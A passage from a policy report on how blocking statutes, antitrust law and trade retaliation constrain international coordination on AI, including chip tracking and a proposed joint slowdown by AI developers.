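On 24 April 2026 the US Treasury blacklisted Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian, which can process about 400,000 barrels of oil a day. It accused Hengli of buying billions of dollars' worth of Iranian oil, some of it from a company linked to Iran's armed forces. The Treasury had already sanctioned four smaller Chinese refineries in 2025. Foreign companies that kept dealing with any of the five risked US penalties, known as secondary sanctions.

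On 2 May the Commerce Ministry issued the first order under the 2021 Blocking Rules, forbidding compliance with the sanctions on all five. According to Geopolitechs' translation, the ministry said the United States was improperly restricting normal trade between Chinese companies and third countries, in violation of international law and without UN authorisation. The EU had objected to American sanctions on similar grounds in 1996.

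China's banking regulator had been more cautious. Just before the May holiday, it told the largest banks to pause new loans to the five refineries but leave existing loans in place, according to unnamed sources in The Edge Singapore's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners*. The blocking order had not yet been issued, so the banks were not defying it at that point. But the instruction suggests that Beijing did not want its biggest banks to test whether the US would enforce its sanctions. Those banks have complied with US sanctions before, even those against senior officials in Hong Kong, because they need access to dollar payments.

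Traders did not expect the order to change that. On 4 May industry sources told S&P Global (2026) that any Chinese bank with international exposure would probably avoid Iran-related transactions. Refiners were setting up new companies with separate bank accounts, and payments for Iranian oil usually went through small local banks that had no access to the dollar system and charged high fees. *F* is close to zero for these banks, so they can ignore US sanctions with or without a blocking order.

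Hengli tried to satisfy Washington even though it was the largest company the order was meant to protect. It denied ever trading with Iran and cut its stake in its Singapore trading arm from 100% to 5%. S&P Global's *Chinese independent refineries return to crude market as prices fall* (2026) reports that by July Hengli had moved away from Iranian crude and was seeking removal from the US blacklist.

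The fall in the oil trade is weaker evidence, and refiners' purchases that summer show little about the blocking order, because so much else was changing. Iranian shipments to China dropped to about 160,000 barrels a day in May from 1.8 million earlier, but a US naval blockade and refinery losses contributed to the drop along with the sanctions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran's Oil Lifeline Faces 'Biggest Test Yet' as China Steps Back* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. issues temporary license for Iranian oil sales* (2026) reported that on 22 June, as part of a ceasefire arrangement, Washington allowed sales of Iranian oil for 60 days. Refiners could then initially buy it without defying the United States, though some other Middle Eastern crude was cheaper by early July. In mid-July Washington renewed its blockade of Iran's ports, which reduced the flow to China again, according to Al-Monitor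 (2026).

The United States was more careful with the banks than with the refineries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned two Chinese banks about secondary sanctions in the spring, but the "economic onslaught" he declared on Iran's finances in August spared China's banks, according to *The U.S. declared an 'onslaught' on Iran. China's banks got a pass* (Tang and Amiri, 2026). Experts cited by Al-Monitor thought Washington feared retaliation, especially limits on critical minerals, ahead of talks between the two presidents. If they are right, China's ability to cut off supplies protected its banks better than an order telling them to ignore the sanctions.

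### Why European firms left Iran

The EU's statute, Regulation 2271/96, works much like China's Blocking Rules. An annex lists the foreign laws it covers. Article 5 forbids European companies to comply with those laws, whether by an act or by deliberate omission, unless the European Commission finds that disobeying them would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's. Courts in the EU may not enforce foreign judgments based on the listed laws, and anyone harmed by the laws' application can claim damages. Each member state sets its own penalties, and in Germany the maximum fine is €500,000.

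The original dispute ended in a political settlement in 1998, with American waivers, so the statute did not face a severe test until 2018. That May, President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal and announced that US sanctions would return. The EU, which supported the deal, added the sanctions to the statute's annex with effect from 7 August, the day the first of them came back into force.

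Large European firms left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total had spent less than €40 million on a large Iranian gas project and had much more to lose in the United States. In May 2018 it said that US banks took part in more than 90% of its financing, Americans held more than 30% of its shares, and it had more than $10 billion of capital invested in the country. It asked Washington for a waiver, did not get one, and withdrew. Daimler, Siemens, Maersk and the carmaker PSA also suspended or wound down business with Iran. They all knew that the French bank BNP Paribas had paid $8.9 billion in 2014 for breaking US sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

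The EU Court of Justice's December 2021 ruling in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* shows why the statute was also hard to enforce. Telekom Deutschland supplied phone and internet services to the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. Telekom's parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States. Less than two weeks after the US blacklisted the bank in November 2018, Telekom cancelled the contracts without giving a reason, and Bank Melli sued.

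The Court held that the statute forbids a company to comply with the listed sanctions even if no American official has ordered it to. A company may still end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it acted because of the sanctions, the company must prove that it had another motive. If it can't, a national court can annul the cancellation, provided this would not harm the company disproportionately. In judging that, the court should consider the likely losses from US penalties and whether the company had applied for an exemption.

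The ruling made the statute more useful to a customer with an existing contract and money for a lawsuit. It did little for new trade, because a European bank can give many plausible commercial reasons for turning down a new Iranian client. The proportionality test also favours the companies most exposed to American punishment, even though their compliance was the most important to prevent.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom tried to remove the danger by keeping payments away from dollars and ordinary banks. In January 2019 they set up INSTEX, a company in Paris. Suppose a German firm sold medicine to Iran while an Italian firm bought Iranian pistachios. INSTEX would arrange for the Italian buyer to pay the German seller, and a matching body in Iran would have the Iranian medicine importer pay the pistachio exporter, so no money would have to cross the Iranian border.

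INSTEX needed roughly equal trade in both directions, but Europe had stopped buying Iranian oil. Its founders also limited it at first to food, medicine and medical goods, which US sanctions already largely exempted. It completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in March 2020. Its shareholders, by then ten European states, decided to close it in 2023 and blamed Iranian obstruction. Even with Iran's full cooperation, INSTEX could not have protected a company like Total, because the United States could still have punished the company directly.

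### Why the airline dispute went the other way

In January 2012 the EU brought aviation into its emissions trading system. Airlines had to report the emissions of every flight to or from an EU airport, including the part outside European airspace, and hand in enough allowances to cover them. Most allowances were free, and airlines were fined €100 for each tonne they failed to cover. As a last resort, the EU could ban an airline from flying there.

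In February 2012 China forbade its airlines to join the scheme or to raise fares because of it without government permission. India also told its carriers not to comply. The United States acted later and less directly, with a law that allowed the transport secretary to bar American airlines from taking part. President Obama signed it on 27 November. The EU had already given way by then. On 12 November the Commission had proposed suspending the charge for intercontinental flights while keeping it for flights within Europe.

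The bans worked in that the airlines obeyed them. Eight Chinese and two Indian carriers failed to report their 2011 emissions. Most other airlines, including the American ones, filed reports. The ten that refused accounted for less than 3% of the emissions the scheme covered, so losing their reports would not have wrecked it on its own.

Governments also applied pressure in other ways. In February 2012 more than twenty states, including Russia and the United States, met in Moscow to list possible countermeasures. The next month Airbus and several European airlines warned European leaders that China was holding up aircraft orders worth $12 billion. The Commission justified its retreat by pointing to progress on a global scheme at the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, which adopted one in 2016. That progress may have been partly a pretext, but it let the EU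 back down without abandoning the idea of charging for emissions.

European firms disobeyed their statute while Chinese airlines obeyed the ban, partly because they stood to lose different things. Total could give up its business in Iran but not its access to American finance. Air China's flights to Frankfurt were a small part of its business, which depended on Beijing for routes, airport slots and aircraft purchases. The Chinese state also controlled the largest airlines, so it had little need to threaten them with fines.

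Compliance is also easier to block when it requires a visible action. A company can obey sanctions simply by declining to trade, and it is hard to prove why it did so. To obey the emissions scheme, an airline had to file reports and hand in allowances, which its government could easily forbid and monitor.

The United States and the EU also differed in how far they would go to punish firms that resisted. The United States was willing to cut foreign companies off from the dollar, and few doubted this after the BNP Paribas case. The EU could have banned Chinese airlines, but China would probably have banned European ones in return, and Airbus was already losing orders. The EU was unwilling to risk that retaliation for a modest charge on long-distance flights. If it had held firm, the airlines would have faced a much harder choice.

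### Inference: a firm with conflicting orders about its chips

None of these disputes concerned AI chips, so applying their lessons to chips is inference. If a coalition required firms to report where advanced chips are and who uses them, and a state outside the coalition forbade this, the outcome would depend mainly on where the information is and which government can hurt the firm more.

A data-centre operator inside the blocking state would probably refuse to report, because its buildings, staff and permits are there and reporting would be visible, as it was for the airlines. China has already blocked a comparable demand for information. The EU was investigating whether Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, had received unfair subsidies, and reportedly demanded extensive records from Chinese banks. On 15 May 2026, in the first use of Decree 835, the Justice Ministry forbade anyone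 to assist those parts of the investigation. On 19 August it issued a second decision against EU subsidy investigations, according to CMS's *State Council Decree 835* (2026). Neither case involved sanctions, so a neutral safety inspection could meet the same response.

A chipmaker based in a coalition country would probably report what is in its sales records, because its government controls its export licences and can punish it at home. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) also doubts that Decree 835 would treat EU requests to parties outside China as improper. But those records cover only the first buyer. If a distributor in a third country resells the chips to a data centre in the blocking state, someone there has to confirm where they went, or the chips have to transmit their location. The blocking state could ban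 chips with that feature, but it would then need another supplier.

The response of a company with large sales on both sides is much harder to predict. Nvidia already has conflicting duties to US export officials and China's competition authority. A company in that position would have a strong reason to ask the coalition for exemptions, and every exemption would leave some chips untracked.

Refusing to sell chips would be easier for firms than reporting on chips, because a refusal requires no act inside the blocking state and may have ordinary commercial reasons. This favours AI agreements that deny chips to outsiders over those that rely on outsiders' firms for information. Existing contracts would still be a problem. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* (2026) warns that a foreign company may be unable to end one by citing a blocked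 measure. Debevoise says Decree 834 could allow China to punish companies that stop supplying Chinese customers in order to obey foreign export controls. A chipmaker might therefore let old contracts expire and sign no new ones.

Private inspectors would be easy targets for retaliation. CTILS's *China's Export Control and Counter-Sanctions Regime* (2026) records that in August 2026 China imposed countermeasures on Compliance Testing LLC, an American company, for helping the US telecommunications regulator act against Chinese firms. An AI testing company that certified Chinese data centres for a foreign regulator might face similar countermeasures. A coalition could instead use government inspectors or firms with no Chinese business, but neither could enter a Chinese data centre without permission.

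Requests for less information might provoke less resistance. Debevoise finds that China objects to discrimination, infringements of its sovereignty and the transfer of data abroad, and advises companies to keep raw data inside China where possible. A check that reported only whether a chip was at its registered site would reveal less than a customer list, but China might still find it unacceptable if it rejected the underlying rule. When the United States announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips in November 2026, including remote access, China's Commerce Ministry objected to the policy itself and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

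Much of the legal conflict would disappear if China joined the agreement, because its 2021 Blocking Rules generally do not apply to measures that carry out China's treaty obligations. If China stayed out, the coalition could probably get reliable reports from firms in member countries, but would have to rely on intelligence and chipmakers' sales records to find chips in China.

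## How is antitrust law used against safety coordination?

A blocking order openly forbids a firm from obeying a foreign rule, but a competition authority can punish the firm for obeying without mentioning the rule, because its formal complaint is about a merger, a contract or market power. Antitrust law (the American name for competition law) can also be used directly against a joint slowdown by AI developers, and in the United States the developers' customers can sue.

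### Nvidia's promise to supply China

In 2019 Nvidia agreed to pay about $7 billion for Mellanox, an Israeli company whose networking equipment links the chips in a data centre. Companies planning a large merger need approval wherever they have substantial sales, so China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), could hold up an American purchase of an Israeli firm. SAMR approved the deal in April 2020 on seven conditions. Two are confidential, according to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia's Mellanox Deal*, and the other five cover bundling, supply, interoperability, open-source software and the protection of information. The supply condition required Nvidia to keep selling its accelerators and Mellanox's equipment in China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

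American export controls made that promise impossible to keep in full. The October 2022 controls covered Nvidia's best AI chips, so Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers. The 2023 controls blocked those too. On 9 December 2024, a week after another round of US chip controls, SAMR announced an investigation into Nvidia for suspected breaches of the Anti-Monopoly Law and the 2020 conditions. On 15 September 2025, SAMR announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated both, but did not explain how. Nvidia replied that it complied with the law.

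Six weeks later Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce, and the White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies. SAMR does not appear to have published a penalty or a formal closure in the Nvidia case. The merger has since caused Nvidia trouble in Washington too. A US lawmaker said the company had agreed to keep critical technology outside the United States to win China's approval (Stan, 2026, *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China's Mellanox approval*).

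If SAMR's finding rests on the supply condition, China has faulted Nvidia for obeying US export controls. A blocking statute also forces companies to choose which country's law to break, but Nvidia had itself agreed to the Chinese obligation, two years before the US rule existed. An AI coalition could tell its chipmakers to refuse any supply commitment that lacks an exception for export controls, but SAMR could then reject the merger.

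### Legal grounds and convenient timing

The legal scholar Angela Zhang argued in *Chinese Antitrust Exceptionalism* (2021) that Chinese competition officials have wide discretion and face little challenge in court, which lets Beijing use their cases strategically in disputes with the United States. The Nvidia case fits her account. SAMR announced its finding while American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid, and the Financial Times reported that the regulator had reached its conclusion weeks earlier and held it back for leverage. The truce is stronger evidence than the timing. If the White House described it accurately, China dropped a competition case in exchange for lower tariffs and a pause in new export restrictions, neither of which would remedy a breach of merger conditions.

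The case did have some basis, because Nvidia had accepted the conditions and then stopped supplying its best chips. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the breach was, since SAMR gave no reasons and two of the conditions are secret. Even when a complaint is legally sound, a regulator can use it strategically by choosing when to raise it.

SAMR had clearer grounds against Qualcomm, an American phone-chip maker that bought Autotalks, an Israeli designer of chips that let cars communicate with each other. According to SAMR, it told Qualcomm in March 2024 to submit the purchase for review. Qualcomm replied that it was dropping the deal, then completed it in June 2025 without telling the regulator. SAMR said Qualcomm admitted all this. But SAMR opened its investigation in October 2025, four months after the purchase and one day after China expanded its export controls on rare earths, as a meeting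 between the American and Chinese presidents approached.

A regulator can also harm a company by withholding a decision. In February 2022 Intel agreed to buy Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli chip manufacturer, for $5.4 billion. China had not approved the purchase when the contract's deadline passed in August 2023, so Intel abandoned it and paid Tower $353 million. Intel could not appeal because there was no decision to appeal against. China gave no reason for the delay, so the only evidence of retaliation is that it coincided with tighter US chip controls.

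SAMR, China's antitrust regulator, has little leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic because they do not offer their models in China. It has much more leverage over the chipmakers whose cooperation compute governance requires. One of them, Nvidia, was also under pressure from a different Chinese regulator over whether its chips could be tracked.

### When the agreement itself is the offence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal per se, which means the defendants cannot justify them. If four developers agreed to test their models jointly for dangerous behaviour, a court would weigh the effects,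 but it would find an agreement to charge the same price illegal whatever their reasons.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output. The antitrust risk depends on how the pause is designed. Felstead's earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), applies US law to four versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In each, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others stop work on similar models.

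| Design | Why the other developers stop | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides alone, under public pressure | Low, since there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between them requires it | High, as a likely limit on output |
| Mutual auditor | Each has promised a shared auditor to stop when told | Substantial, but easier to defend |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation requires it | None |

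Suppose one developer finds that its new model can help design a pathogen. If it has a pausing agreement with two rivals, they must also stop work on similar models, even if those models have passed every test. A court would see three competitors that had agreed to withhold products. Features that make the pause credible, such as notices, inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove the agreement existed.

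Developers might lose even if a court applies the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act reflects Congress's judgement that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by test results, since an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. Courts have also sometimes declined to treat unfamiliar kinds of agreement as illegal per se. But a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages even if they expect to win.

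Other lawyers are less worried. In Law360's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption. Several thought the rule of reason could deal with legitimate cooperation, and one warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

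These objections are more persuasive about testing and standards than about a pause. Felstead also thinks most joint testing and incident sharing would probably be lawful. Whether safety can justify less competition is a harder question. One of the Chamber's experts read the engineers' case as Felstead does and said it arguably rules out that justification. A general agreement to slow progress would therefore be very hard to defend. Developers would have a better chance with an agreement to hold back only models that an independent auditor decides have failed a specific test.

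### The slowdown proposals of 2026

In July 2026 staff at the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement signed by more than 1,200 of them. They urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development, and acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI helped shape the wording. Lobbying for such a framework carries little legal risk, because under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine US courts allow competitors to lobby the government together, even for rules that would limit competition.

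On the morning of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, each developer would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

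Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under Section 1 in *Buist v. Anthropic*. They argue that an agreed slowdown means paying the same price for models that improve less than they would have under competition. They want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

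The plaintiffs will find it hardest to prove that the companies agreed to limit anything. Amodei committed only Anthropic to the first step, admitting evaluators, which does not restrict output. According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed his company to the same step. The limits on progress come in the second step, and Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination there were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The plaintiffs therefore also cite a working group of company representatives that they say had met regularly since July. They concede that the alleged agreement has not yet affected any product. The companies' responses were due in mid-October, and the court's first case conference is on 23 December 2026.

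US regulators have given the companies little reassurance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In 2026 they consulted the public on replacing them, and RAND and other research organisations asked for guidance on AI security, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The Chamber's experts were still calling for guidance in mid-November. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. But speaking for himself, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and antitrust protection, according to Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The administration has dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging",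 according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, because a slower pace could protect the leading companies' position, and regulation that newcomers cannot afford would protect it further. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the exemption request is a ruse. But a company could want a slowdown for both safety and profit, and a law that depended on telling these motives apart would be hard to apply.

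### The climate finance alliances

Republican officials in the United States have already used antitrust law against companies that coordinated for a public purpose. From 2021, banks, insurers and asset managers joined alliances whose members promised to reach net zero by 2050 for the emissions they financed, insured or invested in. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest US banks about the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. In May 2023, 23 attorneys general wrote to members of the insurers' alliance. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the firms had used their shareholdings to reduce coal production. A federal judge let most of that case proceed in August 2025.

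The insurers gave way first. Munich Re left their alliance in March 2023, citing "material antitrust risks". AXA, Allianz and many others followed within weeks of the letter from the attorneys general, and the alliance closed in 2024. Legal risk is a convincing explanation for the departures, because Munich Re named it and the others left so soon after the letter.

Antitrust law explains less about why the banks left their alliance. All six American banks stayed for more than two years after the attorneys general began investigating. They then left between 6 December 2024 and 7 January 2025, after Donald Trump had won the presidential election. Antitrust law had not changed in the meantime, and no court had found against a bank. A cartel case against the alliance would also have been weak, since each bank set its own targets and chose its own customers.

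Texas could also pressure the banks through a state law that denies public contracts to companies that boycott the energy industry. The attorney general ended reviews of several banks' eligibility for municipal-bond business after they left the alliance. The banks could measure what exclusion from that market would cost them.

Canadian and Japanese banks left in early 2025, HSBC, Barclays and UBS followed that summer, and the alliance closed in October. These departures resemble the cascade in the worked example of a coalition, because once the largest American lenders had left, membership was worth less and the remaining banks were more conspicuous. Political pressure probably did most to end the alliance, while the antitrust inquiries gave banks another reason to leave. Some banks may also have wanted to lend more to oil and gas companies, but it is unclear from their public statements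 how much that mattered.

An AI pause would be easier to attack in court than the banking alliance because its purpose would be to limit output. The banking alliance collapsed before any court ruled on whether it was lawful, so members of a pause might also have to withstand legal threats without a ruling in their favour. The US government has since used the threat of antitrust action abroad as well, listing competition inquiries among its possible responses to countries backing a charge on shipping emissions.

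### Which defences would protect developers?

A legal requirement is the safest protection, because companies that stop work to comply with a statute are not conspiring. Felstead calls such a law the cleanest solution. Official encouragement is not enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and accepted their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this was no defence without authority from Congress. Developers that slowed down because the White House had asked them to could be in the same position. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed a federal law that would limit how fast AI systems improve themselves, but Congress has not passed one.

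Congress could instead allow companies to coordinate without forcing them to. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it can reduce their liability from triple to actual damages. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover a pause. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that Congress could add an exception for temporary pauses tied to specific dangers.

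Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would protect companies that share information or jointly delay a model to address listed dangers, including weapons development and the loss of human control. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay and, if sued, prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively to address those dangers. A company that also profited from the delay could find it hard to prove that this was its only purpose.

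Just Security argues that a statute is necessary because agency guidance cannot stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. The argument comes from people who helped develop the proposal behind the bill, but the *Buist* lawsuit and the climate cases support it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange information about computer threats, is a precedent. It became law 20 months after the agencies issued guidance on the same subject. An AI exemption faces stronger opposition. Republican senator Josh Hawley has said "there is no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies.

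Foreign compulsion is a narrower defence, available when another country's law required the conduct. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the US Supreme Court let a case proceed against British reinsurers because British law had allowed their conduct but not required it. Chinese vitamin C exporters had a better argument when American buyers sued them in 2005 for fixing prices and limiting exports, because China's Commerce Ministry told the court that it had ordered them to do so. A jury still awarded the buyers about $147 million in 2013, and the exporters won only in 2021, when an appeals court accepted that Chinese law had required their conduct. A British developer obeying a binding British pause could therefore have a good defence in the United States, but a voluntary pledge at an international summit would not provide one. In China, Nvidia could argue that US law forced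 it to stop supplying, but SAMR's preliminary finding suggests that this argument offers little protection.

A developer can also pause alone without breaching Section 1, which requires an agreement. US courts do not infer an agreement merely because rivals behave alike. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Competitors can carry on during such a pause, however, and Anthropic had warned that pausing alone would change which company was ahead without creating the wider deliberation it wanted. An offer to pause if others do the same is riskier than a simple announcement, because rivals who accept it may have formed an agreement. The FTC has also used a separate law against unfair competition to challenge invitations to collude that nobody accepted.

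### Why an exemption stops at the border

An antitrust exemption applies only in the country that grants it, so other countries can still apply their own competition laws to an agreement that affects their markets. Suppose three American developers agree to delay a model for six months under a US exemption. Customers in Germany also have to wait, so the European Commission could investigate whether the agreement restricts competition in the EU, where fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. China's Anti-Monopoly Law likewise covers conduct abroad that restricts competition in China.

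Regulators sometimes disagree about whether to allow the same agreement. In 2014 three European shipping companies, Maersk, MSC and CMA CGM, planned to pool their vessels on the main east–west routes. The US maritime regulator let the plan go ahead, and the European Commission decided not to open a case. China then prohibited it, and the companies abandoned the whole plan. On AI, the EU's competition chief has argued that competition reduces the risks, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A European regulator who holds that view might be reluctant to allow an agreement among American companies to slow AI development.

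An AI agreement could oblige every member to shield conduct that the agreement requires from antitrust liability, which would remove the conflict between the agreement and members' own antitrust laws. Governments outside the coalition could still bring cases, and if the EU were one of them, it could threaten nearly every leading American developer.

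## Has the threat of lost markets changed rules on technology?

A tariff imposed in response to a rule can hurt any exporter in the country that made the rule, whereas a competition case mainly hurts the company it names. A government buying ban can immediately deprive a company of a major customer. Since 2025 the United States has threatened tariffs over the EU's digital laws, China has discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips that it suspected of hidden tracking, and the US Defense Department has blacklisted Anthropic after the company tried to limit military use of its models.

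### How a Section 301 case runs

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) can open a Section 301 case itself or act on a company's petition. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders include large technology companies, describes the steps that follow. A committee of officials from several departments reviews the complaint, holds public hearings and recommends a response. USTR must also ask the foreign government for consultations and invite comments on any retaliation it proposes. In a case about German drug prices, for example, USTR took comments until 10 August 2026 and scheduled a hearing for 22 September.

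The legal test under Section 301 is easy to meet. The US Trade Representative has to find that a foreign government's policy is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens US commerce, even if it breaks no trade agreement. This may take less proof of injury than other US trade laws require. The US government also decides the case itself, even when it is the one complaining. In 2020 a WTO panel ruled that Section 301 tariffs on China violated trade rules, but the United States appealed to a WTO body that had too few members to hear the case, and the tariffs stayed in place.

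If USTR finds against a country, it can put tariffs or other restrictions on the country's goods, charge fees on its services or restrict them, or withdraw benefits under a trade agreement. It can instead accept a promise to change the policy. The targeted goods can come from outside the industry in dispute. ITIF's paper is about digital rules, but its appendix lists luxury goods and vehicles.

USTR normally has a year to reach a finding under Section 301, but it can move faster. It opened a case on forced labour on 12 March 2026 (USTR, *Section 301 Investigations*), and the resulting tariffs of 10% to 12.5% took effect on 24 July, according to Feng. Trump had earlier used emergency powers to impose tariffs almost at once, until the Supreme Court ruled that he had exceeded his authority. *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines* (Hallam, 2026) describes Section 301 as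 his new means of imposing tariffs. Because the procedure takes months, the other government has time to negotiate or change its rule before its exporters face tariffs.

### Fines, threats and steel

American officials object most to two EU laws. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates how the largest online platforms treat competitors and business users, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers illegal content and transparency. Neither is an AI safety rule, but the Commission also enforces the AI Act, partly against the same companies.

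| Date | EU fine | US response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, under the DMA | White House calls the fines "economic extortion" |
| September 2025 | Google €2.95 billion, under general competition law | Trump threatens a Section 301 case |
| December 2025 | X €120 million, under the DSA | USTR threatens European service companies by name |
| July 2026 | Google €890 million, under the DMA | Trump announces a Section 301 investigation |

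These fines total about €4.7 billion. AlgeriaTech lists those up to December 2025, and *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines* (Fortnam, 2025) reported the September threat.

The fine on X, Elon Musk's social network, was the first under the DSA. The Commission found that X had misled users with its blue check marks, kept an inadequate public record of its advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to data. On 16 December USTR accused the EU of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives". It pointed out that US law allowed fees or restrictions on foreign services and named companies that had enjoyed open access to the American market, including DHL, SAP, Capgemini and the French AI developer Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. A week later the State Department barred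 Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the United States, along with four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

Mistral was an odd company to threaten, since it had asked the EU that summer to pause the AI Act. But a company that fears losing American customers has another reason to lobby against European rules, even those that didn't provoke the threat.

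In November 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also offered the EU a "cool steel and aluminum" deal if it rolled back its technology rules. The United States was charging a 50% tariff on European imports of both metals. Teresa Ribera, the EU's antitrust chief, replied that "the European digital rulebook is not up for negotiation," according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). The tariff was still painful for Europe. Mexico Business News' *US-EU Trade Talks Link Steel Tariffs to EU Tech Rules* reported that Germany's economy minister said many finished machines could not go to the United States and companies' sales were falling sharply.

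The EU did not accept the offer. In April 2026 its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, proposed a "digital dialogue" but ruled out concessions on legislation, according to Euronews (2026). In October the Commission told member states that Washington had repeated its condition, according to POLITICO reporting that Penfrat (2026) reposted. Washington had originally imposed the steel tariffs on national-security grounds, not as retaliation for digital rules. It later used them as a bargaining tool at no extra economic cost, because they were already in place.

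The pressure increased in July 2026. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of Congress had just urged Trump to open a Section 301 case against both laws. Two days after that report, the Commission fined Google €890 million and gave it 60 days to change its practices or face further penalties. Washington said the decision jeopardised the 2025 EU–US trade deal and created "massive uncertainty" for American exporters (*Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, Euronews, 2026). Trump announced his investigation the next day.

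A presidential announcement is only a threat until USTR formally opens a case. The case that advanced that autumn was a different one, opened in March against 16 economies, including the EU, over excess industrial capacity (EY, 2026). In November USTR (2026) ruled against 14 economies. The Commission rejected the charge of European overproduction and asked Washington to respect the 15% tariff ceiling in the trade deal, according to Gaveas's *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ* (2026). *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (Euronews, 2026) reported that new American tariffs were still a threat on 1 December. If they take effect, European exporters will pay more, but nobody will be able to say with confidence how much of the increase is punishment for fining Google.

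### Do the EU's rules discriminate?

ITIF's best evidence is the list of companies the DMA covers. Five of the seven "gatekeepers" are American (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft), and the other two are China's ByteDance and the Dutch travel site Booking.com. A company generally qualifies if it has €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and runs a service with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. The Commission need not prove that a gatekeeper dominates its market, and the gatekeeper cannot defend itself by showing that its conduct helps competition. ITIF concludes that the law looks neutral but in practice burdens American firms and helps their rivals.

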